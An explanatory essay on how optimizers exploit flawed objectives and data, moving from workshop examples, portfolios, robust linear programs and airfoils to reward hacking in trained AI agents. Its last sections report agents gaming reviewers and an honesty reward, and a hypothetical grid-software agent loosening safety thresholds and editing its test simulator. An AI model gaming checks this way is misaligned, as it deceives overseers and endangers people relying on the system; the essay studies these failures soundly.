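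Neth suggests optimizing the best available proxy, stopping when things seem to be getting worse, and then looking for a better proxy. This strategy is less demanding because it requires only a sense of whether true utility is rising or falling. On the table's first route, people using it would stop the robot near the total of 20. The strategy does not guarantee improvement, because true utility may fall from the start, and it works only if the robot lets people switch it off.

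### Omitted things that survive

Many goals that people leave out of an objective are met anyway. If the workshop's owner also wants to use up the wood before it warps, the most profitable plan already does so, because it uses all 120 units. Other omitted goals are met because they normally go together with the stated one. A passenger who asks a driver to get to the airport as fast as possible doesn't need to add "alive", because at normal speeds arriving quickly requires not crashing.

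Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model assumes that every attribute uses up the shared resource and that the robot can change each one separately, so its theorems are a poor guide to goals that depend on each other. But a connection people have observed at normal speeds may not hold for a car driving much faster than anyone has before, and a strong optimizer will choose that speed if the plan scores better.

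The blog post *AGI is likely to be cautious* makes a different objection, that extreme values are optimal only if the optimizer knows its world perfectly. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with the full range of human mental abilities. The post's example is an AGI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible but doesn't know all of physics or whether hostile observers might notice its factories. It would have reason to avoid irreversible steps and to spend its early effort on learning. In the comments, the post's author accepts that Russell's claim may hold in classical optimization, where the optimizer can set a variable to any value at any time, whereas in the real world some changes permanently rule out others.

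Several commenters replied that caution could itself lead to extreme actions. Learning about distant dangers might require a telescope that used up a good part of the Earth's resources, and an AI could take control of the planet without killing anyone while it decided what to do next. The post also concedes that caution probably wouldn't make human survival more likely, since the AI could store human DNA in case it needed people again.

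The replies seem right to me, because uncertainty protects an omitted thing only to the extent that it might serve the stated objective. If the workshop's owner doesn't know next month's chair prices, a profit-maximizing plan might hold back some wood. The plan would include teaching only if a trained apprentice might raise later profits, and only for as many hours as those profits justified.

### A moderate target

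It might seem safer to ask for a moderate amount of something instead of as much as possible. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has pointed out a problem with this. Suppose the workshop should finish exactly 15 tables a week. Write v for the number it finishes, and let the score be −(v − 15)², which is highest when v is 15. Late deliveries and illness make v vary from week to week, so the optimizer maximizes the average score, which works out as:

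average score = −(variance of v) − (average of v − 15)²

The last term is zero for any plan that averages 15 tables, so the only way to improve such a plan's score is to reduce the variance. A plan with a standard deviation of 2 tables scores −4. If the workshop stockpiled a year's supply of wood, hired a spare worker for every job and bought out the wood merchant, it might cut the standard deviation to 0.1 and raise the score to −0.01. The objective doesn't include the cost of any of this.

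In Armstrong's example, a powerful AI with a modest target for table production might build excess capacity, take over its supply chain and remove any people who could get in the way. The number of tables stays ordinary, but the AI makes its variance extremely low, and the harm comes from the steps it takes to do this. Asking for a range, such as 20 to 30 tables, may not solve the problem, because the AI can still try to make production more certain to stay within it.

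Like Russell's argument, this one assumes that reducing the variance uses up something people care about and that nothing else limits how much the optimizer uses. The possible gains also shrink quickly. Once the standard deviation is 0.1, removing the remaining variation would add only 0.01 to the score. Even a small penalty for stockpiled wood and spare workers would outweigh that gain, but someone has to think of including it in the objective.

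## How optimization seeks out errors in data and physics

A formulation can contain every goal and limit that matters and still give a bad answer because some of its numbers are wrong. Dantzig's first diet included 500 gallons of vinegar because his data listed its water content as zero. Small errors can also matter, even when some numbers are too high and others too low, because a solver picks the plan that looks best, and a plan can look best either because it is good or because the errors favour it.

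### The optimizer's curse

Suppose the workshop's owner can add one of three new products, each of which would actually earn 1,000 a year. The owner's estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 100. If the owner picks the product with the highest estimate, that estimate will average about 1,085, so the owner should expect to earn about 85 less than planned. Picking the highest estimate creates this bias even though each estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The optimizer's curse* (2006).

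The effect doesn't depend on the options being equal. If each estimate is right on average, then on average:

estimate of the chosen option ≥ estimate of the truly best option = true value of the best option ≥ true value of the chosen option

The first step holds because the chosen option has the highest estimate, and the last because no option is better than the best one. The gap between the two ends is the expected disappointment. For equally good options with independent, normally distributed errors, it grows with the number of options:

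| Number of options | Expected disappointment (standard deviations of the error) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

A solver chooses among far more than 1,000 plans, but plans that use the same coefficients share the same errors, so the table doesn't apply directly to solvers.

Disappointment shrinks when one option is clearly better than the others. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, disappointment is 0.54, and the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time. With gaps of three standard deviations, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. These numbers come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to* the original paper, which had printed 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error.

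The owner can be disappointed with the result without having chosen badly. If all three products would earn 1,000, the owner loses nothing by picking any one of them. An error harms the choice only when it ranks a worse option above a better one.

### The Bayesian correction

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate toward what is typical for options of that kind. Suppose the true values of such options have mean m and standard deviation τ, and an estimate V has an error with standard deviation σ. If both are normally distributed, the average true value of an option with estimate V is:

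m + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (V − m)

Suppose new products have earned 1,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 100. The owner has a careful estimate of 1,200 for a bench, with σ = 100, and a rough estimate of 1,300 for a wardrobe, with σ = 200. The corrected estimates are 1,100 for the bench and 1,060 for the wardrobe, so the owner should make the bench. When all the estimates are equally reliable, the correction lowers the owner's expectations without changing the ranking.

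Choosing by the corrected figures removes the expected disappointment because each figure already accounts for everything the owner used to make the choice. Learning that an option came first therefore gives no further reason to lower its figure. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains that choosing this way also improves the decisions.

This works only if m, τ and σ are right and the new options resemble the old ones. An owner who has never made furniture for hospitals has no record from which to take m and τ. A statistician can sometimes estimate them from the current options, an approach called hierarchical Bayesian analysis. According to a statistics blog post also titled *The optimizer's curse* (2026), its author reached much the same solution in an article that appeared a year after Smith and Winkler's and that almost nobody cited.

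The problem is common in online business. Companies test many changes to a website on random groups of users and launch the ones that do best. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the measured effects of the launched changes are often too high and their confidence intervals invalid. The paper's method shrinks the estimates.

### Error maximization in portfolios

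Unlike the owner, who could choose only one product, an investor can put any amount into each asset, so a small error can lead to an enormous position. The standard method, which Harry Markowitz published in 1952, takes estimates of each asset's expected return, its volatility and its correlation with the others, and computes the best trade-off between return and risk. In *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, Michaud (1989) wrote that the method's main problem was a "tendency to maximize the effects of errors in the input assumptions".

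*1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006) gives an example with two assets. Both have an expected return of 8% a year and a volatility of 20%, and their correlation is 0.99, so the best portfolio is half of each. If the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9% instead of 8%, the portfolio with the highest ratio of estimated return to volatility holds 635% of the investor's money in the first asset and −535% in the second. A negative holding means borrowing the asset and selling it (short selling).

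| Portfolio | Predicted return | True expected return | True volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each | 8.5% | 8% | 19.9% |
| Optimized | 14.4% | 8% | 25.9% |
| Optimized, no short selling | 9% | 8% | 20% |

The error of one percentage point raises the predicted return by almost six points compared with an equal split, but the actual return stays the same and the risk goes up. Without short selling, the solver can at most put everything into the first asset, which costs the investor almost nothing.

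DeMiguel and colleagues then compared 14 portfolio models on seven sets of real monthly returns. None of the models, including several Bayesian ones designed to correct for estimation error, consistently beat an equal split across assets. Models that allowed short selling did much worse than those that banned it. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that, for US stocks, the basic Markowitz method would need more than 3,000 months of data to beat an equal split with 25 assets, and more than 6,000 months with 50. Investors typically use 60 or 120 months.

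In 2006, the finance researcher Mark Kritzman called "error maximization" hype, using two examples, one with eight countries' stock indexes that had nearly identical returns. The table shows why such examples can look harmless, since moving money between near-identical assets hardly changes the result unless the positions are extreme. In a comment on Kritzman's article, Michaud (2019) reran the examples with estimates from 60 months of simulated returns. In the eight-country case, the optimized portfolio should have had a Sharpe ratio (return per unit of risk) of 37% but averaged 30%, while an equally weighted portfolio gave 35%. In the other example, the optimized and equally weighted portfolios performed about the same. Michaud has an interest in the question because he runs a firm with its own modified optimization method.

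*In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) attributes the poor results of optimized portfolios to short samples. Kritzman and colleagues found that optimized portfolios usually beat equal shares when the estimates came from longer records. This is compatible with DeMiguel and colleagues' results, because they too expected optimization to win with long records and few assets. Both papers in effect agree that five or ten years of returns are too little to optimize on. An investor with 50 assets would need about 500 years of returns, far more than is available.

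### Linear programs under tiny changes

An error in a constraint can do more damage than one in the objective, because it can make the plan impossible to carry out. A binding constraint has no slack at the optimum, so a small random error in its coefficients has about an even chance of making the plan violate it. If a table really takes 4.04 units of wood instead of 4, the workshop's best plan needs 120.8 units, but the workshop has only 120.

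Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, tested 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a standard public collection. They assumed that coefficients were exact if they appeared in equations or were simple fractions, and that coefficients such as −8.598819 were measurements or forecasts. They solved each program and then changed the uncertain coefficients at random by up to 0.01%. In 13 of the 90 programs, the original solution then violated some constraint by more than 50% of its limit. The violation exceeded 100% in six of these and reached 210,000% in one, PILOT4.

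*Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009) prints in full one of PILOT4's constraints, which requires a long sum to be at least 23.4. At the solver's optimum, the sum is exactly 23.4, but one term is about 104,958 and the others add up to about −104,935. If the coefficients behind the negative terms are off by 0.1%, the sum can fall by 105, or about 450% of the limit. With random errors of up to 0.1%, the solution violates the constraint half the time, and the average violation is 125% of the limit.

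The optimized portfolio had the same weakness, with 635% in one asset and −535% in another. When a plan depends on large amounts cancelling out, a small percentage error in either amount can exceed the difference between them.

However, the percentages can exaggerate the harm. A shortfall of 105 is 450% of the limit but only 0.1% of the amounts on each side. Whether anyone would notice it depends on what the constraint represents. In the other 77 programs, no violation exceeded 50%.

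### Robust optimization and its price

*Robust optimization* replaces each constraint with one that must hold for every value the data might take. The modeller first describes these values as an *uncertainty set* U. For a problem that minimizes a cost c·x subject to Ax ≤ b, the robust version is:

- minimize t
- subject to c·x ≤ t and Ax ≤ b for every (c, A, b) in U

If the workshop's owner thinks that furniture might take up to 5% more wood and labour than the data show, the worst case is that everything takes 5% more. The best robust plan is then about 19 tables and 19 chairs, for a profit of 952. The owner gives up 48 in profit for a plan that works anywhere in that range.

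When each coefficient aⱼ has its own possible error δⱼ, the modeller can choose between two forms of the constraint:

- Σaⱼxⱼ + Σδⱼ|xⱼ| ≤ b, which protects against every error taking its worst value at once
- Σaⱼxⱼ + Ω√(Σδⱼ²xⱼ²) ≤ b, which is less strict and suits independent random errors

If the errors are normal with standard deviations δⱼ, setting Ω to 5.24 keeps the chance of a violation below one in a million. In both forms the safety margin grows with the size of the amounts xⱼ, so a plan that relies on huge amounts cancelling out needs a large margin.

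Protecting the NETLIB programs against errors of 0.1% never worsened the objective by more than 1%. The loss was larger for an antenna that Ben-Tal and Nemirovski designed from 40 concentric rings in *Robust optimization* (2002). The optimizer sets the weight of each ring's signal so that the antenna has a sensitivity of 0.9 to 1 in the wanted directions and as little as possible in the others. The table gives the highest sensitivity in the unwanted directions over 100 trials in which each weight was slightly off.

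| Design | No errors | Errors up to 0.1% | Errors up to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimum | 0.018 | 97 to 536 | 2,469 to 11,552 |
| Robust, independent errors | 0.065 | 0.065 to 0.066 | 0.066 to 0.071 |
| Robust, worst case | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.108 to 0.115 |

On paper, the robust designs are about 3.6 and 6 times worse than the ordinary one, but the ordinary one is useless once built. Errors of 0.1% could have this effect only if the ordinary design's weights added up to more than 100,000 in absolute value before cancelling.

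Robust optimization protects only against errors inside the uncertainty set U. Ben-Tal and colleagues explicitly assume that the decision maker is responsible for the consequences only when the true data lie in U. If the workshop's owner allows for a 5% error in wood but forgets the labour limit, the solver returns 57 chairs instead of 60, and they still take 171 hours of labour.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski give a more realistic example, in which a frame of thin bars is optimized to be as stiff as possible under one particular load. Under a different load, only 1% as large, the frame's compliance (a measure of how much it gives) was 17 times higher than under the main load. They then added small loads at every joint to the uncertainty set. The new frame withstood them and lost only about 0.2% of its stiffness under the main load, but an engineer had to think of the small loads before the model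 could include them.

Choosing the set is also difficult when the errors are large. *Addressing Estimation Errors through Robust Portfolio Optimization* (Cornuéjols and colleagues, 2024) maximizes a portfolio's worst-case return over an ellipsoid of possible expected returns. An earlier robust portfolio was among the models that failed to beat an equal split across assets in DeMiguel and colleagues' comparison.

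### Drela's airfoils

Engineers often know that operating conditions will vary but can simulate only a few of them. *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization* (Drela, 1998) shows what an optimizer does with such a sample. Mark Drela, an aeronautical engineer, designed an airfoil, the cross-section of a wing, for a human-powered aircraft called *Daedalus* in 1987, and later tried to improve it by computer. The decision variables were the heights of waves added to the airfoil's surface, and the objective was to minimize drag at a given lift coefficient, a measure of how much lift the wing produces for its size and speed. The aircraft would fly at lift coefficients of about 1.0 to 1.5.

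Drela first minimized an airfoil's drag at a lift coefficient of 1.25, with no limits on its shape. The airfoil soon became too thin to build. After several attempts, he settled on constraints for its thickness at two places, the angles of its front and back edges, and its tendency to pitch nose-down. The optimizer then found a shape with clearly lower drag at that lift coefficient. Drela reports a drop of 13%, from 0.0994 to 0.0836, but those numbers differ by 16%, and his graph's drag axis runs from 0.0080 to 0.0100. The decimal points are probably misprints, as is at least one other figure.

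The wing improved only at the sampled condition. On a wing like this, the smooth layer of air near the surface separates from it, becomes turbulent and reattaches further back, leaving a bubble of slow air that adds drag. The optimizer had added a bump to the surface that filled the bubble. But the bubble moves when the lift changes. At lower lift, the air separated from the bump itself and formed a bigger bubble. At higher lift, the air became turbulent well ahead of the bump, which increased friction and soon made the wing stall.

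Giving the optimizer more shape variables made the airfoil worse in practice. As the number of variables rose from 5 to 40, drag at a lift coefficient of 1.25 kept falling, but the range of lift over which the new airfoil beat the old one shrank almost to nothing.

Drela next minimized a weighted average of the drag at lift coefficients of 1.0 and 1.5. The new airfoil had a bump for each condition and higher drag between the two conditions. It was still worse in practice than the original, though by less than before. With 90 variables and six lift coefficients from 0.8 to 1.6, the airfoil had six bumps. Its drag still dipped at each sampled condition, but much less than before. Drela thought denser sampling would probably smooth out the bumps and leave a slight improvement over the original at lower lift, although the shape would be hard to build.

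The surface also had small ripples. They had almost no effect on drag, so, like the near-ties in the workshop, they were not a result of the solver exploiting the model.

Drela concluded that the formulation was at fault, not the optimizer, which had correctly solved the problem he gave it. He added that the faults weren't obvious in advance, and that designing with an optimizer still took trial and error, except that he was now adjusting the formulation instead of the airfoil.

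He had more success with an airfoil for jet aircraft. Optimizing it for a single speed, 0.74 times the speed of sound, cut drag by 37% at that speed but raised it considerably at lower speeds. When he optimized for four speeds instead, the result looked like an attractive improvement on the original, despite slight bumps and a few features that might be impractical.

### NASA's work on robust airfoils

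Drela suspected that the number of sampled conditions has to grow in proportion to the number of shape variables. Li, Huyse and Padula (2001), in *Robust Airfoil Optimization to Achieve Consistent Drag Reduction Over a Mach Range*, a NASA report, proved a version of this. Suppose there are m shape variables and r sampled speeds, and the optimizer minimizes a weighted sum of the drag at those speeds. For each speed, the *gradient* lists how fast the drag changes with each shape variable. Then:

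1. At the optimum, the weighted sum of the r gradients is zero, because otherwise a small change of shape would reduce the total.
2. One gradient is therefore a combination of the others, so together they span at most r − 1 dimensions.
3. If r is no larger than m, some change of shape is perpendicular to all r gradients. A small step of size t in that direction changes the drag at the sampled speeds only in proportion to t².
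4. At any other speed whose gradient isn't perpendicular to that direction, a step one way or the other reduces drag in proportion to t.

When t is small, t² is far smaller, so the designer could have reduced drag at an unsampled speed while barely increasing it at the sampled ones. The formulation didn't count that reduction. Avoiding this problem requires at least m + 1 sampled speeds, though the proof doesn't show that m + 1 is enough for a good airfoil.

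Each extra speed requires more simulation, so Li and colleagues looked for a method that works with fewer speeds. Their *profile* method uses the smallest change of shape that reduces drag by about the same percentage at every sampled speed. They compared it with ordinary optimization at four fixed speeds, and with an earlier method by Huyse and Lewis that changes the four speeds at random after each step. All three methods started from the same simple airfoil, with 20 shape variables. The table gives the reduction in drag across 24 speeds from 0.7 to 0.8 times the speed of sound.

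| Method | Average reduction | Smallest reduction at any speed |
|---|---|---|
| Profile method, four speeds | 69.7% | 1.4% |
| Four fixed speeds | 81.1% | 46.2% |
| Four speeds, moved at random | 82.6% | 49.6% |

The airfoil optimized at four fixed speeds had the expected dips in drag at those speeds, but it had less drag than the profile method's airfoil over the whole range. So a design fitted too closely to a sample isn't always worse than a more cautious one. The simulator in this test ignored the air's viscosity, so it couldn't reproduce the bubbles that had caused Drela's bumps.

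Moving the sampled speeds removes the reward for fitting the shape to any one of them. Padula and Li later combined features of the two NASA methods in *Options for Robust Airfoil Optimization Under Uncertainty* and found that fixed and random speeds gave similar results. The airfoils had less drag over the whole range of speeds, even when the method allowed drag to rise at individual sampled speeds. Padula and Li note that Hicks and Vanderplaats warned in 1977 that minimizing drag at one speed could raise it at nearby speeds.

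### Learned models of physics and chemistry

Accurate simulations can take hours, so engineers often train a neural network on simulation results and optimize against this stand-in, called a *surrogate*. The surrogate's optimum can lie where the surrogate is wrong, an old problem that appears even with a straight line. A teaching note from the University of Utah, *Role of a modelling error an optimization problem*, describes a response that rises almost linearly over the usual range of x and then bends down. A linear model works well within that range, but maximizing it sends x far outside. The note advises improving the model rather than capping x, because an arbitrary cap would give an answer far from the true optimum.

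How much accuracy is enough depends on where the errors are. If a surrogate's error never exceeds e for any possible design, the design it ranks highest is at most 2e worse than the true best, because the surrogate can overrate the chosen design by at most e and underrate the best one by at most e. Engineers usually run a weaker test, measuring the average error on designs similar to the training data. *HFORD* (2026), a paper on components for high-frequency chips, uses the term "optimization illusion" for a surrogate that does well on such a test but fails at the optimum found with it.

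A learned model's error can be much larger at the optimum than on average. NeuralFoil, a learned model of airfoils, has average drag errors as low as 0.37% in ordinary flow and 2% after a stall. But when *ShapeBench* (2026) used it to maximize the ratio of lift to drag, the ratio at the best design was off by about 9% from the simulator that NeuralFoil imitates. When the same benchmark used another learned model to minimize the drag of a car, every optimizer produced cars with an unrealistic, drooping rear, for which the model predicted very low drag.

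In *EngiBench* (2025), surrogates for a power-electronics circuit failed in all ten runs. The best trade-offs found with them differed sharply from the circuit simulator's results for the same designs. Averaging several networks, a common precaution, didn't prevent this.

The damage depends on how well the training data cover the region around the optimum. *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design* (2026) used a surrogate to design two kinds of filter. For filters that block a band of frequencies, searching with the surrogate alone did significantly worse than searching with the accurate solver. It did better for filters that let a band through, possibly because these were more common in the surrogate's training data.

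Training data that covers the search space well can remove the problem. In *Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Design Exploration on High Performance Computing Systems* (2026), AI agents looked for the surface shape that most affects the jet of metal when a copper plate hits a copper target at 2 km per second. Only four numbers described the shape, and the surrogate was trained on 1,024 simulations spread across their allowed ranges. Full simulations confirmed that the surrogate had found the right region.

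Chemists have far more possible designs to search and usually much less data. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a review, warns that an agent may produce molecules that score well but are unstable, toxic or hard to make. The system in *PairIT* (2026) proposes improvements to a known molecule, and a learned model of the desired property scores them. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting molecule, the system converged on molecules that the scoring model wrongly rated highly and that had almost nothing in common with the original. With the penalty, the molecules stayed similar to the original and still scored well.

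The penalty keeps the search where the surrogate has data, at the risk of missing designs that are both new and good. *Inverse Modeling for Laser Pulse Shape Design in Inertial Confinement Fusion* (2026) gives a reason for such limits: the gap between a pulse's actual result and the target is at most the gap the surrogate predicts plus the surrogate's error for that pulse. A predicted gap of zero therefore does not guarantee a good result if the pulse is unlike any in the data. The method adds terms to the objective that penalize implausible pulses, and when one of these terms was left out, it never learned to produce physically workable pulses. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, review many other methods for cases where no new data are available, including surrogates trained to be more reliable on unfamiliar designs.

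When engineers can run new simulations, they can check the designs the optimizer selects and add the results to the surrogate model's training data. *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (2026) did this for electronic power modules. In the first round, the surrogate underestimated stress the most, by about a quarter, in the designs selected for the lowest stress in their ceramic layer. Two rounds of new simulations removed most of the error for the best compromise designs.

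A surrogate can also be inaccurate and still pick the right design, for example if it overrates every design equally. *Fidelity Regret* (2026) therefore measures how much worse a design chosen with a low-compute simulator is when a more accurate one evaluates it. Passing this test validates the low-compute simulator only for the models and designs tested.

The accurate simulator is also a model, with errors of its own. In the power-module study, the calculated ceramic stress changed by up to 16% for some designs depending on how finely the simulator divided the module. Its warping predictions differed from measurements by 15% to 34%. More simulations bring the surrogate closer to the simulator but can't correct the simulator's own errors. None of the optimized modules was built for testing.

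## Proxy objectives and trained agents

A *proxy objective* is a measurable quantity that someone optimizes in place of what they want. For example, an engineer who wants low drag might minimize a neural network's estimate of drag. AI developers depend on proxies when they use *reinforcement learning*. A system attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. The score rarely captures everything the developers want.

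People often use three terms for what can go wrong interchangeably, but they describe different things. *Goodhart's law* is about a statistical relationship. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that any observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Specification gaming* is behaviour that, as the AI company Anthropic describes it, satisfies the letter of a task but not necessarily its spirit. *Reward hacking*, as the US standards agency NIST uses the term, occurs in training when a model settles on unintended solutions that earn a high reward.

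Suppose the workshop's owner notices that weeks with more finished chairs bring in more money, and starts paying the apprentice per chair. If chairs and income then stop rising together, that is Goodhart's law, whatever the reason. If this happens because the apprentice now makes wobbly chairs that nobody buys, it is also specification gaming. It would be reward hacking if the apprentice were an AI system and the payment were its training signal.

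Many people also say "reward hacking" when a finished model cheats on a test. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses the term this way but notes that the model receives no reward during a test. The model's behaviour on the test is evidence of what it learned in training.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing a metric can break its relationship with a goal. Plain solvers produce three of them.

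In a *regressional* effect, the metric equals the goal plus random error, so selecting for a high score also selects for a high error. The optimizer's curse is an example. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the effect with drafting basketball players on height alone, and calls it the easiest kind to beat because a Bayesian correction can account for the error. Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable. Both are right, because the correction removes the overestimate but can't recover a better option that was missed because of noise in the metric.

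In an *extremal* effect, the relationship holds in the ordinary range and fails outside it. A wind gauge, for example, may read too low at speeds above those it was designed for. Learned models of physics failed this way when the optimizer left the region their training data covered. The workshop's formulation without the labour limit also failed this way once the reported profit passed 1,000.

In a *causal* Goodhart effect, acting on the metric breaks its link with the goal. Someone who uses wind measurements to choose sites for windmills may build so many that they slow the wind. Something similar happened in the energy models with renewable targets, where the solver raised renewable generation by wasting power, so the extra generation replaced no coal.

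An *adversarial* effect requires a second agent with goals of its own. In a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. A plain solver can't produce this effect by itself, because it has no goal apart from the objective in the formulation. People around the solver still can. For example, product managers have a reason to inflate their estimates if they know that the solver will fund whichever product has the highest one.

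### When more optimization makes things worse

Under a regressional effect, raising the metric may still help, but less than expected. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that whether it helps depends on how common very large errors are. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the effect is weak. If the error has a thicker power-law tail than the goal, meaning that huge errors are more common than hugely valuable options, then among the top scores, a higher score goes with a lower true value.

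The effect of errors in the score depends on how they are distributed. Suppose the true values of the options are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1. If the errors have the same distribution, options that score 4 are worth 2 on average and options that score 6 are worth 3, so a higher score is still better. Now suppose the score is exact for 999 options in 1,000 and 100 too high for the remaining one. An option that scores 4 is worth 4, but options that score around 100 are worth zero on average, the same as a random pick. A search through ten options will almost always avoid these errors, but a search through 10,000 will almost always choose an option with one. Dantzig's list of 500 foods had this kind of error, a badly wrong figure for vinegar.

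Some early measurements of this effect come from language models. In a common training method, people compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to score well with the reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a stronger "gold" reward model as the standard of true quality. Optimizing too hard against the weaker model eventually lowered the gold score. They suggest answer length as one possible cause. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to value length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

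Gao and colleagues thought the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that their results might not hold once models could. Models now run code and use tools in training, where a set of tests often provides the score. This lets them exploit the tests, files and machines that produce the score, as well as a reward model's mistakes. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic rolled back a training run in which agents had learned to write for reviewers who were not mentioned in their instructions. The same agents had gamed a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.

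### A theorem about catastrophe

Exploits like these are mostly harmless, and developers can usually fix them. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026), ask when the same process would lead to disaster. They study *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes and ignore how the agent reached them. Their model has three parts:

- The true reward r* gives the value of each outcome to the designer, from −1 to 1.
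- The proxy reward r̂ is fixed in advance. It can depend on what the designer wants, but not on which outcomes the agent will turn out to be able to reach.
- The agent knows its environment and chooses the policy (its plan for acting) with the highest expected proxy reward.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe relative to two baselines. The *contemporary value* V₀ is the best average true reward from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network, for example, would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The *primordial value* V̄ is the best average true reward from perfectly optimizing an objective that contains no information about what the designer wants. A superintelligent robot that maximized a random function of its camera images might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable.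 They expect V̄ to be far below V₀, and they call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between the two, which only a highly competent agent could cause.

Their main theorem is that if the agent's average performance is at least V†, then:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

The left side is the information, in bits, that the proxy carries about the true reward. On the right, σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent optimizes the uninformed objective. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how different two biased coins are. For each outcome, the highest chance a capable agent has of bringing it about is averaged over environments, and p is the largest of these averages. The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution and are unrelated to which outcomes are within reach.

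Marklund and colleagues work through a special case of the formula in which every outcome is either safe, with a reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, pointing to a safe one takes about 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. But the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be reachable. If each is reachable with a probability of one in a million, there are in effect a million possible situations, and the proxy has to rank a safe outcome first in each of them, which takes about 10 million bits. If being safe half the time is enough, D falls to about 4 bits and the total to about 4 million.

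Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective counts outages and checks that the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds and edits the simulator to keep passing the tests. The designer could rule this out after noticing it, but the paper argues there are too many such failures to list in advance. A single outcome in this example is a long record of future requests, data and logs that might take terabytes to describe, and a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of such outcomes.

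In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, the harm comes from attributes missing from the proxy. In this model, the proxy can cover every outcome and still be inaccurate for the ones the agent reaches.

### Limited capability

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Here the agent maximizes λ times the expected proxy reward, minus a penalty for moving away from a random choice among the best uninformed policies. A small λ means weak optimization. Some combination of proxy and λ gives an average true reward above V₀, however few bits the designer can provide. The result requires only that there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and that policies that look equally good in advance sometimes differ in reality.

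Suppose an agent has 1,000 such policies. Of these, 899 are ordinary, with true reward 0.5 and proxy score 0. Another 100 are good, with true reward 1 and proxy score 1. The last is disastrous, with true reward 0 and proxy score 2. The limited agent chooses each policy with probability proportional to e^(λ × proxy score).

| λ | Average true reward | Chance of the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.1% |
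| 1 | 0.61 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 0.74 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 58% |
| 10 | 0.005 | over 99% |

As in the website example, optimization improves the average up to a point and then ruins it. Even at λ = 3, which has the highest average in the table, the agent has a 12% chance of choosing the disaster. The theorem is about averages, so "safe" here doesn't mean that a disaster is unlikely. The theorem also doesn't specify which λ a designer should use.

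### Testing the assumptions

The claim that a safe objective needs a prohibitive amount of information depends heavily on the numbers assumed. Ten million bits is only 1.25 megabytes. With a reachability of one in a billion, the total would be 1.25 gigabytes, which is easy to store but harder to collect from people. A comparison between two answers provides at most one bit, so collecting 1.25 gigabytes would take at least 10 billion comparisons. The bound becomes prohibitive only under assumptions like terabytes per outcome, and nobody has measured these quantities for a real system.

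The independence assumption is also unrealistic, because people's preferences follow patterns. Someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike most others. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to known groups of outcomes, where all outcomes in a group have the same reward. They argue that this grouping hardly helps, because similar outcomes tend to be reachable or unreachable together. If each outcome instead had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being reachable, a group of a million would almost always contain a reachable one, and the factor 1/p would shrink to about 1.

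The truth is probably somewhere in between, and exactly where matters a lot. A huge number of outcomes fit the description "the grid keeps running as it does now", and a capable agent could nearly always reach one of them. It is hard to write a description that fits those outcomes but excludes every disaster, and the theorem doesn't establish how many bits that would take.

The theorem's most important assumption is that the agent perfectly optimizes an objective that never changes. Marklund and colleagues don't claim that current systems do this. Developers usually stop training early and then deploy the model with its parameters frozen, so it isn't explicitly optimizing anything while people use it. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such a system is safe. They also expect an agent to do better if the designer keeps correcting the objective, or if the agent can ask about outcomes it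 is unsure of. A solver given a finished formulation gets no corrections and can't ask questions. The theorem therefore applies to trained agents only to the extent that they, like solvers, optimize a fixed objective.

### How far a trained agent resembles a solver

Reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that scores well, regardless of why, so over many attempts it acts as a search for high scores. It can therefore find loopholes in the same way a solver does, which is the main reason to expect trained agents to resemble solvers.

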